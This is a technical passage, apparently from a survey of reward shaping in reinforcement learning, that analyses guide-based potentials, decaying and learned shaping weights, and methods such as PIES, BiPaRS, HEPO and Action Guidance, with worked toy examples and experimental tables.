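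Cui and colleagues also asked whether successful distillation taught the student anything new. On the AIME problems, the trained students did much better than the original on the first attempt, but the gap closed as the number of attempts grew. After up to 1,024 attempts per problem and a check by hand, they found no problem that a trained student could solve and the original could not. This makes sense because the reward only scores what the student writes, so it can make a rare good answer common only if the student already produces it sometimes.

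### Guides that see more than the learner

A designer can often give the guide information that the learner will not have once deployed. In simulation, a robot's guide can read the exact position of every object, while the learner gets only camera images. Such a guide is easier to build and usually performs better, but its actions may be wrong for a learner that has less information.

Suppose a prize of 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and opening a door ends the episode. A note on the wall shows which door to open, and reading it takes one step. The guide knows where the prize is and opens the right door immediately. With γ = 0.9, a learner that doesn't know where the prize is earns 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.9 by reading the note first.

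The guide never reads the note and never opens the wrong door, so the reverse KL penalty is infinite for anything the learner can do. The penalty becomes finite if the guide instead opens the right door 98% of the time, opens the wrong one 1% of the time and reads the note 1% of the time. It is then about 4.6β for reading and about 1.6β on average for guessing, so reading is better than guessing only if β is below about 0.13. With a higher β, the learner copies the guide's confident behaviour without knowing the answer, and opens the wrong door half the time.

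The same situation arises in language models when the teacher is a version of the student with extra information. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) calls this on-policy self-distillation, and Liu and colleagues mention variants that use earlier attempts together with feedback on their errors. Developers don't need a larger model, and the teacher and student write in a similar style, which avoids some of the problems with teachers that differ greatly from the student. But a teacher that has seen the solution may go straight to it and assign low probability to trying out an idea or checking a step, which the student still needs to do.

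*When to Follow the Teacher* proposes weighting each of the teacher's actions by how much it changes the student's own expected reward. Opening a door without reading the note would then get no credit for the teacher's knowledge, because the student's average return from that action is only 0.5. *StepOPSD* (2026), a method for models that use tools over several turns, computes advantages from the task reward and uses the gap between teacher and student only to adjust them. It cites potential-based shaping as a precedent, but the invariance theorem does not cover such adjustments.

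## Rewards from a guiding policy's value estimates

A designer can estimate how well the guiding policy would do from each state, and reward the learner for reaching states where the estimate is high. By contrast, a penalty for disagreeing with the guide teaches the learner to act like the guide, even where the guide is wrong.

The corridor guide that moves left in cell 2 and right everywhere else reaches the exit from cell 3 and earns 1. It never reaches the exit from cells 0, 1 or 2, so its values there are zero. With these values as the potential, moving right from cell 2 earns an added reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, even though the guide moves left there. But the added reward for moves between cells 0, 1 and 2 is always zero, whereas an imitation penalty would correctly favour moving right in cells 0 and 1. The guide's values can correct a single bad move, but they don't indicate which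 way to move among states from which the guide always fails.

### Estimating the values

The designer runs the guide many times and records the states and rewards from each run, or rollout. The return that follows a visit to state s is one noisy sample of V^g(s), the guide's value function. A neural network trained to predict these returns averages them over similar states. If the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, V^g(s) is the guide's probability of succeeding from s.

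The samples can be very noisy. If the guide succeeds from some state 65% of the time, an average over ten rollouts has a standard error of 15 percentage points. Suppose one action leads to success 65% of the time and another 60%. The designer needs about 750 rollouts after each action before the difference is twice its standard error. A network reduces this number by pooling data from similar states. The guide also stays the same throughout training, whereas the learner's own values change whenever its policy does, so the designer can collect the guide's rollouts once and keep using them.

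The rollouts cover only the states that the guide visits. If the learner finds a different way to do the task, it will enter states where the network has to extrapolate.

### Which uses keep the best policy

With V^g as the potential, the shaped reward is

r + γV^g(s′) − V^g(s).

Averaged over the possible next states, this is the guide's advantage A^g(s, a), because Q^g(s, a) is the average of r + γV^g(s′). The learner therefore trains on the guide's advantages. Over a whole run the intermediate values cancel, as they do for any potential, so for every policy π

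V^π(s₀) = V^g(s₀) + E[ A^g(s₀, a₀) + γA^g(s₁, a₁) + γ²A^g(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The first term does not depend on π, so the policy with the highest sum of advantages is also the best policy for the task. The equation also shows that a policy does at least as well as the guide if it never takes an action with a negative advantage.

When the coin-toss policy is the guide in the corridor, every step right has a positive shaped reward, and a step left or into the wall has a negative one of the same size.

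The designer can also keep the task reward and add α times the advantage, with α above zero:

r + α[ r + γV^g(s′) − V^g(s) ] = (1 + α)r + γαV^g(s′) − αV^g(s).

This reward equals the task reward multiplied by 1 + α, plus a potential-based reward with Φ = αV^g. Neither change affects the best policy. The result holds even for a poor estimate of V^g, provided that the same estimate is used for the current and next states and is zero at terminal states. The result does not cover a network that outputs advantages directly, because the network's errors may not cancel.

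The guarantee also requires the learner to add up the rewards over the future. Some programs instead use the guide's advantage to score single actions. Suppose a learner is at a junction where the left road leads to a sure reward of 0.5 and the right road leads to a puzzle. Solving the puzzle gives a reward of 1. A skilled player always solves it, but the guide solves it only one time in five. Without discounting, the guide's value is 0.2 at the puzzle and 0.5 at the junction, because the guide turns left there. Turning left therefore has an advantage of 0, and turning right has an advantage of −0.3.

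A skilled learner that adds up its shaped rewards gets −0.3 for turning right and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for solving the puzzle. Its total of 0.5 beats the zero it would get on the left by the same margin as in the original task. But a learner that compares only the advantages of the two turns goes left, however good it is at puzzles.

Giving the learner a bonus of V^g(s′) for each state s′ it enters is also unsafe. With the coin-toss policy's values, moving back and forth forever between cells 3 and 2 would earn about 5.9, compared with 1 for finishing from cell 3.

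### A mediocre guide in a text game

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) used a guide's advantages to train a language model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The player has 30 moves to complete a task, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, by typing commands like "go to shelf 1". The player must often search for the object first and receives a reward only at the end.

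The learner is a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. In each round of training, the current learner plays many games, and the program averages the returns that followed each state-action pair. A second model learns to predict these averages, which are estimates of Q^π(s, a) for the policy π that played the games. Researchers call this second model a process reward model because it scores each step, not just the outcome. The learner then trains to choose actions with high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from its policy at the start of the round.

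For the shaping experiment, Choudhury replaced the averages with

(1 − α) Q^π(s, a) + α A^g(s, a).

With α = 0, the guide has no influence. With α = 1, the learner's own returns drop out, which Choudhury describes as imitation learning in the style of AggreVaTe, an older method. The learner then takes the action after which the guide would do best, instead of copying the guide's actions, so it can outperform the guide. However, it still evaluates each action as if the guide would play the rest of the game.

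The mixture can change the best policy. The term −αV^g(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so the learner ranks actions by a weighted average of its own action values and the guide's. For a learner that has mastered the puzzle, this average at the junction is (1 − α) + 0.2α = 1 − 0.8α for turning right and 0.5 for turning left, so the learner turns right only if α is below 0.625.

Choudhury set α to 0.5 and allowed 10,000 rollouts for estimating the learner's values. The guide succeeded in 65.0% of games, and its value function came from 70,000 of its own rollouts. With shaping, the learner's success rate rose steadily to 82.0% over 700 training steps, 17 percentage points above the guide's. Another learner imitated the guide's games and then trained by reinforcement learning without shaping, also with 10,000 rollouts. Its success rate began at 64%, dropped to 32% and then recovered.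 Choudhury attributes the drop to noise in the scores.

The comparison favours shaping, since training without shaping did not use the 70,000 extra rollouts. It shows that a designer who already has many rollouts of a mediocre guide can use them to steady the training of a better policy, but not that shaping reduces the total number of rollouts. Choudhury reports only one learning curve per method and one value of α above zero. With about 135 games in a test set, chance can easily move a success rate by three or four points, but the gap to the guide's success rate is much larger.

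Other changes to the training worked about as well. Starting half of the training examples from states that a stronger expert had visited raised the success rate to 82% in one round, and prompting the model to explore different strategies raised it to 84%. After three rounds without any guide, the success rate was 88.1%.

### When another policy's values mislead

In *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing OpenAI's reasoning model o1, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) warn against using one policy's value function to reward another. They write that Xiong et al. (2024) found such shaping harmful. The source they cite is a code repository by Wei Xiong and three colleagues, part of the open-source project RLHFlow.

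The results the project published with one of its models concern choosing answers, not training with a shaped reward. A language model wrote 1,024 answers to each mathematics problem, and a scorer picked one. The scorers learned from data labelled with Math-Shepherd, a method that has a model complete a partial solution several times. The share of completions that reach the right answer estimates the partial solution's value for the model completing it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by DeepSeek-7B on two sets of problems, with scorers trained on data from DeepSeek-7B itself or from another model, Mistral-7B.

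| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no choice | 83.9 | 38.4 |
| Most common answer | 89.7 | 57.4 |
| Step scorer, DeepSeek data | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| Step scorer, Mistral data | 91.9 | 56.9 |
| Whole-answer scorer, DeepSeek data | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| Whole-answer scorer, Mistral data | 90.3 | 54.9 |

The step scorer scored only 1.1 points lower on GSM8K and 1.2 lower on MATH when it used another model's data. On MATH it still did far better than a single answer, though slightly worse than taking the most common answer. The whole-answer scorer did better on MATH with the other model's data than with data from the right model. These figures suggest that another policy's values are a little less accurate, not that they are harmful.

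Training with a scorer could do more damage than using it to choose among finished answers, because training moves the learner towards whatever the scorer overrates. Choudhury observed this with a scorer trained on 10,000 rollouts. After 400 training steps, the learner's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while its scores kept rising. The scorer had estimated values for the policy at the start of the round, and the learner's policy had since changed. Before the fall, this learner had done as well as the shaped one, though it may have started from a better policy. Re-estimating the values after each round helped, and the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds.

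Yet an outdated scorer was useful for selection. The program sampled 16 candidates at each turn and took the one with the highest score. With the first scorer, this raised the success rate of the policy the scorer was trained on by only three points, to 67.9%, but it raised the success rate of the next round's policy from 73.9% to 84.3%. A value function from a different policy is therefore not harmful in itself.

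The warning from Zeng and colleagues makes most sense when the values serve directly as rewards. They describe Math-Shepherd as using Q^π as the reward at intermediate steps. If these rewards are summed, a ten-step solution with an estimated 80% chance of success at every step receives 8, while an equally reliable five-step solution receives 4, so the learner benefits from writing longer solutions. If the same estimates are used as a potential, extra length adds no reward, even if the estimates come from a very different policy.

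When the values rank actions directly, as in ALFWorld, the similarity between guide and learner should matter. The guide there won 65.0% of its games and the imitating learner started at 64%, so the guide's values were probably close to the learner's own, and less noisy because they came from seven times as many rollouts. Half of each score also came from the learner's own returns. As the learner improves, the guide's values will be increasingly too low for states that only the learner can exploit, like the puzzle at the junction.

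The opposite mismatch can occur when the guide is much stronger than the learner. A strong mathematics model may be able to finish a proof from a compact formula that a weaker model cannot use, so it assigns high values to steps that leave the weaker model stuck. Choudhury tried only one guide, so the experiment does not show how similar the guide and learner have to be.

### Following a single recording

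Sometimes the designer has a recording of the guide but cannot run the guide itself. The values of recorded states are easy to compute. If the recorded run reaches the goal k steps after a state and earns a reward of 1 there, that state's value is γ^(k−1). The recording gives no values for states it never visits, so the designer needs a way to measure how far the learner has strayed from it.

*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) uses a distance that the designer supplies. It needs one recording, which may contain states without actions. At each step, the learner observes its own state and a target, the next state in the recording. The potential is minus the distance to the target. On an open grid with γ = 0.9, a learner that keeps pace with the recording stays one cell behind its target and earns an added reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 per step. If it stands still while the target moves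 away, its first two added rewards are −0.8 and −0.7.

The target is part of what the learner observes, so the potential is still a function of the state and the invariance theorem applies. Including the target also does not change the best policy, because the task reward does not depend on it. The program also reuses each of the learner's stored moves with a new target, chosen from the states the learner reached, and recomputes the added reward. This gives the learner practice at reaching targets even when it has failed to follow the recording.

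The D-Shape experiments used Q-learning on grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 cells. The learner lost 1 per step until it reached the goal in the opposite corner or 500 steps had passed. One recording led to the goal, and three others ended 2, 4 or 6 cells away (4, 8 or 12 on the largest grid). Over 30 runs per setting, D-Shape learned faster than plain Q-learning and two earlier methods that use recordings, and it reached the best possible return with all four recordings.

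A plain penalty for distance from the target, without the potential form, also led to the best return at its usual weight, but more slowly. With a weight of 25, the learner moved away from the best return, as expected of a reward without the guarantee. Most of the gain came from the shaping. Without either the shaping or the reuse of moves, learning was about as slow as with plain Q-learning, even though the learner was still shown its target.

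These grids had no obstacles, so the number of cells between two points was the true distance. With walls, the same potential could lead the learner into a dead end next to the recorded path.

### Learning the distance from earlier data

In *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) learn this distance from experience instead. In their task, a simulated robot arm pushes a puck into a slot with walls on three sides. Before training on this task, the arm practises pushing the puck to random spots up to 10 centimetres away, with no slot present. From this practice, a network learns to estimate the discounted value of reaching a given nearby spot, which is higher when the arm needs fewer steps.

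For each recorded point within range of the puck, the program then adds the estimated value of getting to that point and the value of following the recording from there to the slot. The potential is the largest of these sums. Multiplying the two values would be closer to a true discounted value, because the discount depends on the total number of steps to the recording and along it. The sum can be as high as 2, while V∗ is never above 1, so the potential is only a rough estimate of V∗.

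The potential of the goal is 1, although episodes end there, which breaks the rule that terminal states should have a potential of zero. Here the exception is harmless. A run that reaches the goal after T steps has a shaped return of

γ^(T−1) + γ^T − Φ(s₀) = (1 + γ)γ^(T−1) − Φ(s₀),

which still favours finishing as soon as possible.

Koprulu and colleagues also lower the learner's discount factor at the start of training. They leave γ unchanged in the added reward, but the learner's own discount factor starts at zero and rises to γ. At zero, the learner simply takes the action with the best immediate shaped reward. This is closely related to Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning. If the learner's discount factor is λγ, the shaped reward can be written as

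r + (1 − λ)γΦ(s′) + [ λγΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ].

The part in brackets is potential-based for the lower discount factor, so it does not affect the best policy. The rest is the reward from Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning, with Φ as the heuristic. As in that paper, errors in Φ can change which policy is best until the discount factor returns to γ.

Koprulu and colleagues prove that, under strong conditions, even a learner with a discount factor of zero will reach the goal. Every state must lie within range of some recording, and in every state some action must raise the estimated value of reaching each nearby target by at least a fixed percentage. The estimates need not give the right number of steps.

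The table shows each method's final success rate, averaged over ten learners. The puck started either in a single area or in one of two areas, with one recording for each area. In the last column, the learner had to infer the puck's position from a cloud of measured points. "Replay" means the learner also trained on the expert's recorded states and actions.

| Method | One area | Two areas | Point cloud |
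|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 30% | 47% | 85% |
| Potential only | 88% | 95% | 93% |
| Potential, rising discount | 69% | 76% | 95% |
| Replay and potential | 99% | 77% | 94% |
| Replay, potential, rising discount | 99% | 76% | 95% |
| Direct imitation of 100 recordings | 51% | 22% | 0% |

The potential gave better results than replay alone in every column, by a wide margin in the first two. It also did not limit the learner to the quality of the recording. The expert, a hand-written program, took 100 steps, while the shaped learners needed about 30. The comparison does not count the practice before the task, which only the methods with the potential used.

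According to Koprulu and colleagues, a rising discount factor can speed up learning substantially, but the table shows no clear gain in final success. The averages combine learners that almost always succeed with learners that almost never do. For one starting area, learners with the potential and a rising discount factor had a median success rate of 98% but an average of 69%, which is consistent with three failures among ten learners. Without the rising discount factor, the average was 88%, which is consistent with one failure. The two extra failures could easily be due to chance, but they could also come from following the potential too closely early on, since the arm had practised without the slot's walls and its estimates did not account for them.

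## Setting and reducing the weight of the added reward

A designer who has chosen an added reward still has to decide how much it should count. The learner usually trains on r + λF, where the weight λ is zero or more. (The λ in Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning has a different role, because it also sets how far the learner looks ahead.)

In the corridor with a bonus for stepping right, a large λ makes looping more rewarding than finishing. A very small λ avoids this but may be too weak to help. Suppose every reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. To detect a bonus of 0.1 at twice its standard error, the learner has to try each of the two moves about 8 times in a cell. A bonus of 0.02 takes about 200 tries of each move, and a bonus of 0.01 takes about 800. By then the learner will probably have found the exit by chance.

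The right weight also differs between tasks. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, by Chi-Chang Lee and colleagues, compares several ways of using heuristic rewards on 29 simulated robot tasks. Learners trained on a weighted sum of the task reward and an expert's heuristic reward did slightly worse than those trained on the heuristic reward alone, possibly because no single weight suited all the tasks. The best weight can also change during training. A reward for walking like a human may help a humanoid robot take its first steps, but later keep it from finding a faster gait.

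### Fixed schedules and PIES

The simplest remedy is to start with a high λ and lower it to zero on a fixed schedule. Once λ is zero, the learner trains on the task reward alone, so any guarantee its algorithm has for the original task applies again if it still explores. But its value estimates still contain the old bonuses. With a step size of 0.1, each update to an estimate removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the error takes 22 updates. In practice it takes longer, because each update relies on estimates for the next state, which also contain old bonuses.

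PIES (policy invariant explicit shaping) avoids this by storing the advice separately. Behboudian and colleagues proposed it after they found the flaw in dynamic potential-based advice. The learner keeps two sets of estimates. Q(s, a) comes from the task reward alone. Φ(s, a) comes from the negative of the advice reward, so −Φ(s, a) estimates how much advice reward is still to come. When the learner acts greedily, it takes the action with the highest

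Q(s, a) − ξ Φ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode, so the advice stops having any effect after C episodes.

For any fixed policy, Q − ξΦ is the value of that policy under the reward r + ξR_adv, where R_adv is the advice reward. PIES therefore favours the same actions as a weighted added reward would, but cutting ξ changes the learner's choices immediately. When the adviser in the corridor gives 0.3 for each step right and ξ = 1, looping between cells 2 and 3 scores higher than finishing. Finishing scores higher once ξ falls below about 0.89, which happens after six episodes with C = 50.

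When ξ reaches zero, PIES becomes ordinary Sarsa on the original task, starting from the estimates learned so far. Sarsa with a table of estimates converges to the best policy from any initial estimates if it keeps trying every action in every state while gradually reducing its step size and exploration. PIES therefore has the same guarantee however bad the advice is, although the guarantee does not limit how much time bad advice can waste.

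In the 2 × 2 grid with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal, PIES found the best policy. With good advice, it learned only slightly faster than plain Sarsa, which needs few episodes on such a small grid. It learned clearly faster on the 20 × 20 grid and in pole balancing, where Behboudian and colleagues tested only good advice.

They also chose C to suit the advice. On the small grid, the best values were 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who knew that an adviser was bad could ignore it. The experiments do not show how PIES performs when C is wrong, for example when bad advice lasts for 50 episodes.

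### Weights that depend on the learner's success

Instead of a fixed schedule, the program can lower the weight as the learner improves. Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, do this for simulated robot arms. After each attempt, a vision-language model looks at frames from the recording and writes a short, structured report on what went wrong. The program converts the camera images, the goal and the report into vectors. The added reward is positive when the current image moves closer to the goal and to the report in this vector space. Its weight is

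ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P),

where P is an estimate of progress between 0 and 1. If the limits were 0.1 and 0.5, the weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 at P = 0.5 and to 0.1 at P = 1.

P is either a running average of the success rate or the square of the share of recent steps that moved the robot closer to the goal, whichever is larger. If 80% of the steps move it closer, P is at least 0.64, even if the robot has never succeeded. The program can therefore withdraw much of the help from a robot that keeps approaching the goal without reaching it.

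The task reward is −1 on every failing step and 1 on success, and the program adds the extra reward only on failing steps. The extra reward lies between −1 and 1 and its weight stays below 1, so the shaped reward on a failing step is always negative. This limits the damage that bad guidance can do, but the best policy may still change, because the weight never falls to zero and the program uses the tanh function to compress the potential differences that make up the extra reward. For example, ignoring discounting, four gains of 0.25 followed by a loss of 1 should cancel. After compression, the gains add up to 0.98 and the loss is only 0.76, so the robot earns 0.22 for returning to where it started.

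Chowdhury and colleagues report average success 5.3% higher than with earlier methods on Meta-World tasks with fixed goals, 9.0% higher with random goals, and 17% higher on the Robotic Fetch tasks. These gains are for the whole system, and the changing weight is only one part of it.

A changing weight can also spoil an exact potential difference. If the program multiplies each difference by the current weight λ_t, the discounted sum over an endless run becomes

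−λ₀Φ(s₀) + γ(λ₀ − λ₁)Φ(s₁) + γ²(λ₁ − λ₂)Φ(s₂) + …

While the weight is falling, the learner receives a small extra reward for being in states with a high potential. A weight that falls by 0.001 per step adds at most 0.001 per step if no potential exceeds 1. The extra reward disappears if the designer treats λ_tΦ as the potential and uses

F = γλ_{t+1}Φ(s′) − λ_tΦ(s),

which is the form for changing potentials that Devlin and Kudenko proved safe. Changing the weight only between episodes also works, because the potential is then fixed within each episode.

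Bahrpeyma calls shaping "dynamic" when the program revises the added reward after training has begun, and asks what the revision depends on. If the potential depends only on the training step, the designer can include the step in the state, and the invariance guarantee applies to this enlarged task. If it depends on the learner's success rate, value estimates or stored experience, the state must include those too. A guarantee for that enlarged process does not imply that the best policy in the original environment stays the same. So even without tanh, the theorem would not directly cover a success-dependent weight like LAGEA's.

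Bahrpeyma distinguishes methods that change the reward from those that leave it alone and change how the learner chooses actions. PIES belongs to the second group, so its guarantee has to come from Sarsa instead of the invariance theorem. He considers it an open problem how quickly methods in the first group can change the reward before learning becomes unstable.

### Learning the weights

A single weight treats good and bad parts of a heuristic alike. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train a second neural network to set a weight z(s, a) for every state and action, so the learner's reward is

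r + z(s, a) F(s, a).

BiPaRS, a bilevel method from Hu and colleagues, adjusts the weights of the added reward during training. It alternates between an inner problem, which trains the policy on the shaped reward with the weights held fixed, and an outer problem, which changes the weights so that the resulting policy earns more task reward. The weights can be negative, which turns a reward into a penalty.

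If both problems could be solved exactly, the result would be at least as good as training without F, because the weights could all be zero. In practice, the program adjusts the weights in small steps, in the direction that increases the task return. To find that direction, it has to compute how the weights affect the policy.

In an example with one state and two actions, action A has a task reward of 1 and action B has 0.5, but F mistakenly gives B a bonus of 1. With a weight of 1, B is worth 1.5, so the next policy update makes B more likely and the task return falls. A slightly lower weight would have made the update less harmful, so the outer step reduces the weight. Once the weight is below 0.5, A has the higher shaped reward too, but the weight keeps falling and becomes negative, because a penalty on B moves the policy to A even faster.

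Hu and colleagues derived a formula for the outer step, assuming that the policy changes smoothly with the weights. It contains the derivative of the policy with respect to the weights, which the program cannot compute directly, so they tried three approximations:

- Explicit mapping gives the current weights to the policy network as an extra input. The program can then compute how its output would change if they were different.
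- Meta-gradient learning looks at the latest policy update and computes how different weights would have changed it.
- Incremental meta-gradient learning also takes account of earlier updates, since the weights affected those too.

The tests used pole balancing with PPO, with 20 runs per setting and episodes of up to 200 steps. The learner received a reward of -1 when the pole fell, and the added reward was 0.1 for pushing in the direction that corrects the pole's tilt. With discrete actions, PPO alone balanced the pole for about 170 steps, and PPO with any form of shaping balanced it for close to 200. With continuous actions, the results differed little, and the two meta-gradient versions raised the average weight of the added reward from 1 to about 1.5 and 1.8.

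Then they reversed the advice, so that pushing in the right direction reduced the reward by 0.1. A learner that added this reward at full weight did badly throughout. With continuous actions, explicit mapping reached about 130 steps, and the meta-gradient versions came close to the roughly 180 that PPO reached without bad advice. In the discrete version, they even did better than PPO. The average weights became negative, as in the example with two actions. New learners that used these weights from the start learned much faster.

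But the advice in both experiments was either all good or all bad, so one weight for all states would have been enough. Hu and colleagues tried this and found that a single learned weight worked better and faster than any of their three versions. They then made the added reward helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. The single weight now did worse, and the separate weights did best. A single learned weight is the better choice if a designer expects the heuristic to be right in every state or wrong in every state, and separate weights are needed only if its quality varies between states.

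The method also helped with simulated robots that were given a questionable added reward for using little motor torque. On a hopping robot, both meta-gradient versions did far better than the other methods. Both versions first reduced the torque and later increased it again, apparently after the weights had adjusted.

The theorem gives the direction of the outer step but does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy. The outer step can change the weights only when task returns differ. In pole balancing, every fall produces such a difference. In a maze where the learner has never reached the exit, all task returns are zero and the weights do not change, so whether the learner finds the exit depends on the designer's initial weights.

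*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Dhawal Gupta and colleagues, 2023) also uses two levels of optimization and evaluates a learned reward function by the task return. Bahrpeyma groups it with the work of Hu and colleagues, among methods that adjust shaping weights or a replacement reward according to measured task performance. The usual invariance theorems do not apply to a reward that replaces the task reward instead of adding to it, so such a method needs its own proof.

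### Requiring an improvement

A bilevel method has to work out how each weight affects the policy. Lee and colleagues instead train two policies and compare their results on the task. The first, π_H, trains on the heuristic reward h alone. The second, π, trains on both rewards, with the condition that it does at least as well on the task as π_H:

maximize J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H).

In Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), J is the expected return from the task reward and H is the expected return from the heuristic reward.

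To enforce the condition, the program trains π on the reward (1 + α)r + h, where α is a multiplier that cannot fall below zero. After each round of training, it updates the multiplier:

α ← α − η [ J(π) − J(π_H) ],

with a step size η. If π does worse on the task than π_H, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If π does better, α falls. Dividing the whole reward by 1 + α leaves the best policy unchanged, so this amounts to training on r + λh with λ = 1/(1 + α). The heuristic's relative weight is therefore at most 1. Unlike a decay schedule, HEPO raises this weight again when the learner does well, and it need not end at zero.

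Each policy collects half of the experience and both learn from all of it. HEPO therefore needs no more experience than ordinary PPO, but it has to store and train two policies. Lee and colleagues expect the extra memory to be a problem for large language models.

HEPO does not guarantee that π becomes the best policy for the task. In the corridor, let h be 0.3 for each step right. A policy trained on h alone loops forever and earns no task reward, so J(π_H) = 0. Every policy, including one that loops, meets the condition J(π) ≥ 0. With α = 0, HEPO's objective also favours looping, because a bonus of 0.3 outweighs the reward for finishing.

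An earlier method by some of the same researchers, EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), compares π with a policy trained on the task reward alone. If that policy has found the shortest route in the corridor, it earns 0.729 from cell 0, and π must earn as much. Raising α to just over 0.12 is enough to make finishing better than looping. In general, if the comparison policy is optimal for the task, any policy that meets the condition is also optimal. But a policy trained without shaping may never find the exit, and then the condition again rules nothing out.

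The same comparison works with a guiding policy. TGRL, which Idan Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a learner that has a teacher with a counterfactual learner that has none. With the corridor guide that moves left in cell 2 and a penalty of β = 1 for each disagreement, the best policy never reaches the exit. If a learner without the guide reaches the exit, the comparison shows that the guide is harmful. Reducing β below 0.9 makes overruling the guide worthwhile. If neither learner reaches the exit, both earn zero, and the comparison gives no reason to change β.

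### How well HEPO works

Of the 29 robot tasks, 9 came from Isaac Gym and 20 from a benchmark for two-handed manipulation. Both benchmarks include carefully engineered heuristic rewards. The task reward was the distance or speed achieved in movement tasks, and 1 for success in manipulation tasks. Lee and colleagues ran each method five times per task, scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and PPO trained on the heuristic alone scored 1, then averaged the middle half of the runs.

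HEPO had the highest average. On a typical task, it had a 62% chance of beating PPO with the heuristic alone, and the confidence interval excluded 50%. EIPO and Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning outperformed training on the task reward alone, but not training on the heuristic alone. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone.

A learner can be slow even if the best policy is unchanged, so the result does not show that policy invariance rarely holds in practice, as Lee and colleagues conclude. They also made the unusual choice of using the heuristic reward itself, h, as the potential, so the added reward was the discounted change in h. A useful potential estimates the return still to come, whereas h scores a single step. Their version of Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning also used h as its value estimate. The experiment is a fair test of putting a ready-made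 heuristic reward straight into these formulas, but it does not test either method with a good value estimate.

A second experiment tested heuristics written by less experienced people. Twelve graduate students each had a short time to write a reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. They could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward. Half used HEPO and half used PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit one method. Lee and colleagues then trained new policies on all twelve rewards. In the table, a score of 1 is the result of PPO with the benchmark's expert heuristic.

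| Method | Score | Chance of beating heuristic-only PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, heuristic only | 0.44 | 50% |
| Heuristic-Guided RL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

HEPO was clearly better than PPO for nine of the twelve rewards, and its average came close to that of the expert's heuristic. Some students weighted the terms badly. One, for example, gave the penalty for large movements a weight of 1, where the expert used 7.5. Two others reversed the sign of the distance term, so the arm earned more for moving away from the cabinet.

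Part of HEPO's advantage over PPO may come from training on the task reward, which heuristic-only PPO never receives. The results for the students' rewards lack a useful comparison with a plain sum of the two rewards. The test also covers only one task.

Lee and colleagues also tested the choice of comparison policy on an ant-like robot, the cabinet task and a robot hand. When they replaced the heuristic policy with one trained on the task reward alone, performance dropped, sometimes below that of heuristic-only PPO. The heuristic policy performs better on such tasks, so having to match it is a more useful condition, though this offers no protection when the heuristic policy fails completely.

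### Guiding only the data

A designer can avoid having to remove the added reward by training the final policy only on the task reward and using a second policy, trained with shaping, to help collect useful experience. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) trains a main learner on the sparse task reward and an auxiliary learner on a shaped reward. At each step, the auxiliary learner chooses the action with probability ε, and otherwise the main learner does. Both train on the same runs. ε stays at 0.95 for a while and then falls, usually to zero.

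The auxiliary learner chose most of the actions, so the program has to correct the main learner's updates for the difference between the two learners' action probabilities. If the auxiliary learner took an action with probability 0.9 and the main learner would have taken it with probability 0.1, the main learner's update weights that action by the ratio of the two, one ninth. The program limits the effect of large ratios, as PPO does, which makes training steadier but the correction inexact.

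Huang and Ontañón used three tasks in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. In the first, the learner got a point for each valid attack on the enemy. In the second, it got a point for each combat unit it produced, which requires harvesting resources and building a barracks first. In the third, it got 1 for beating an opponent that moved mostly at random, and −1 for losing. The shaped rewards also included points for intermediate steps, such as harvesting or moving closer to the enemy base. The table gives the average task reward per game over ten runs.

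| Training | Attacks | Combat units | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Short guidance | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Short guidance, empty batches skipped | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Long guidance | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Long guidance, empty batches skipped | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Guidance that falls only to 50% | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |

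With short guidance, ε began to fall after 800,000 steps and reached zero after another million. With long guidance, these periods lasted two million and seven million steps. "Empty batches skipped" means that a learner ignored batches of experience that contained none of its own reward. Huang and Ontañón suspected that too many such batches made the main learner settle on a policy too early. Skipping them made short guidance work on the second task but made long guidance worse, so they call the evidence inconclusive.

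Guidance worked much better than the task reward alone on the first two tasks. On the third, only some versions did well, and their results varied a lot from run to run. The learner trained on the shaped reward often collected resources and built units without winning. When guidance was long and empty batches were skipped, the main learner almost always attacked early with its workers, an efficient way to beat a random opponent.

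The learners played the second task differently, which the average scores don't show. With the shaped reward, the learner harvested all the resources before it built any combat units, probably because harvesting was the easiest reward to get. With short guidance, the main learner harvested and built at the same time. In the games that Huang and Ontañón show, it had three combat units at time 890, while the shaped learner had three at time 1,410. But with long guidance, the main learner also left the combat units until last. Although it had never received a reward for harvesting, most of its experience came from a learner that had been rewarded for it.

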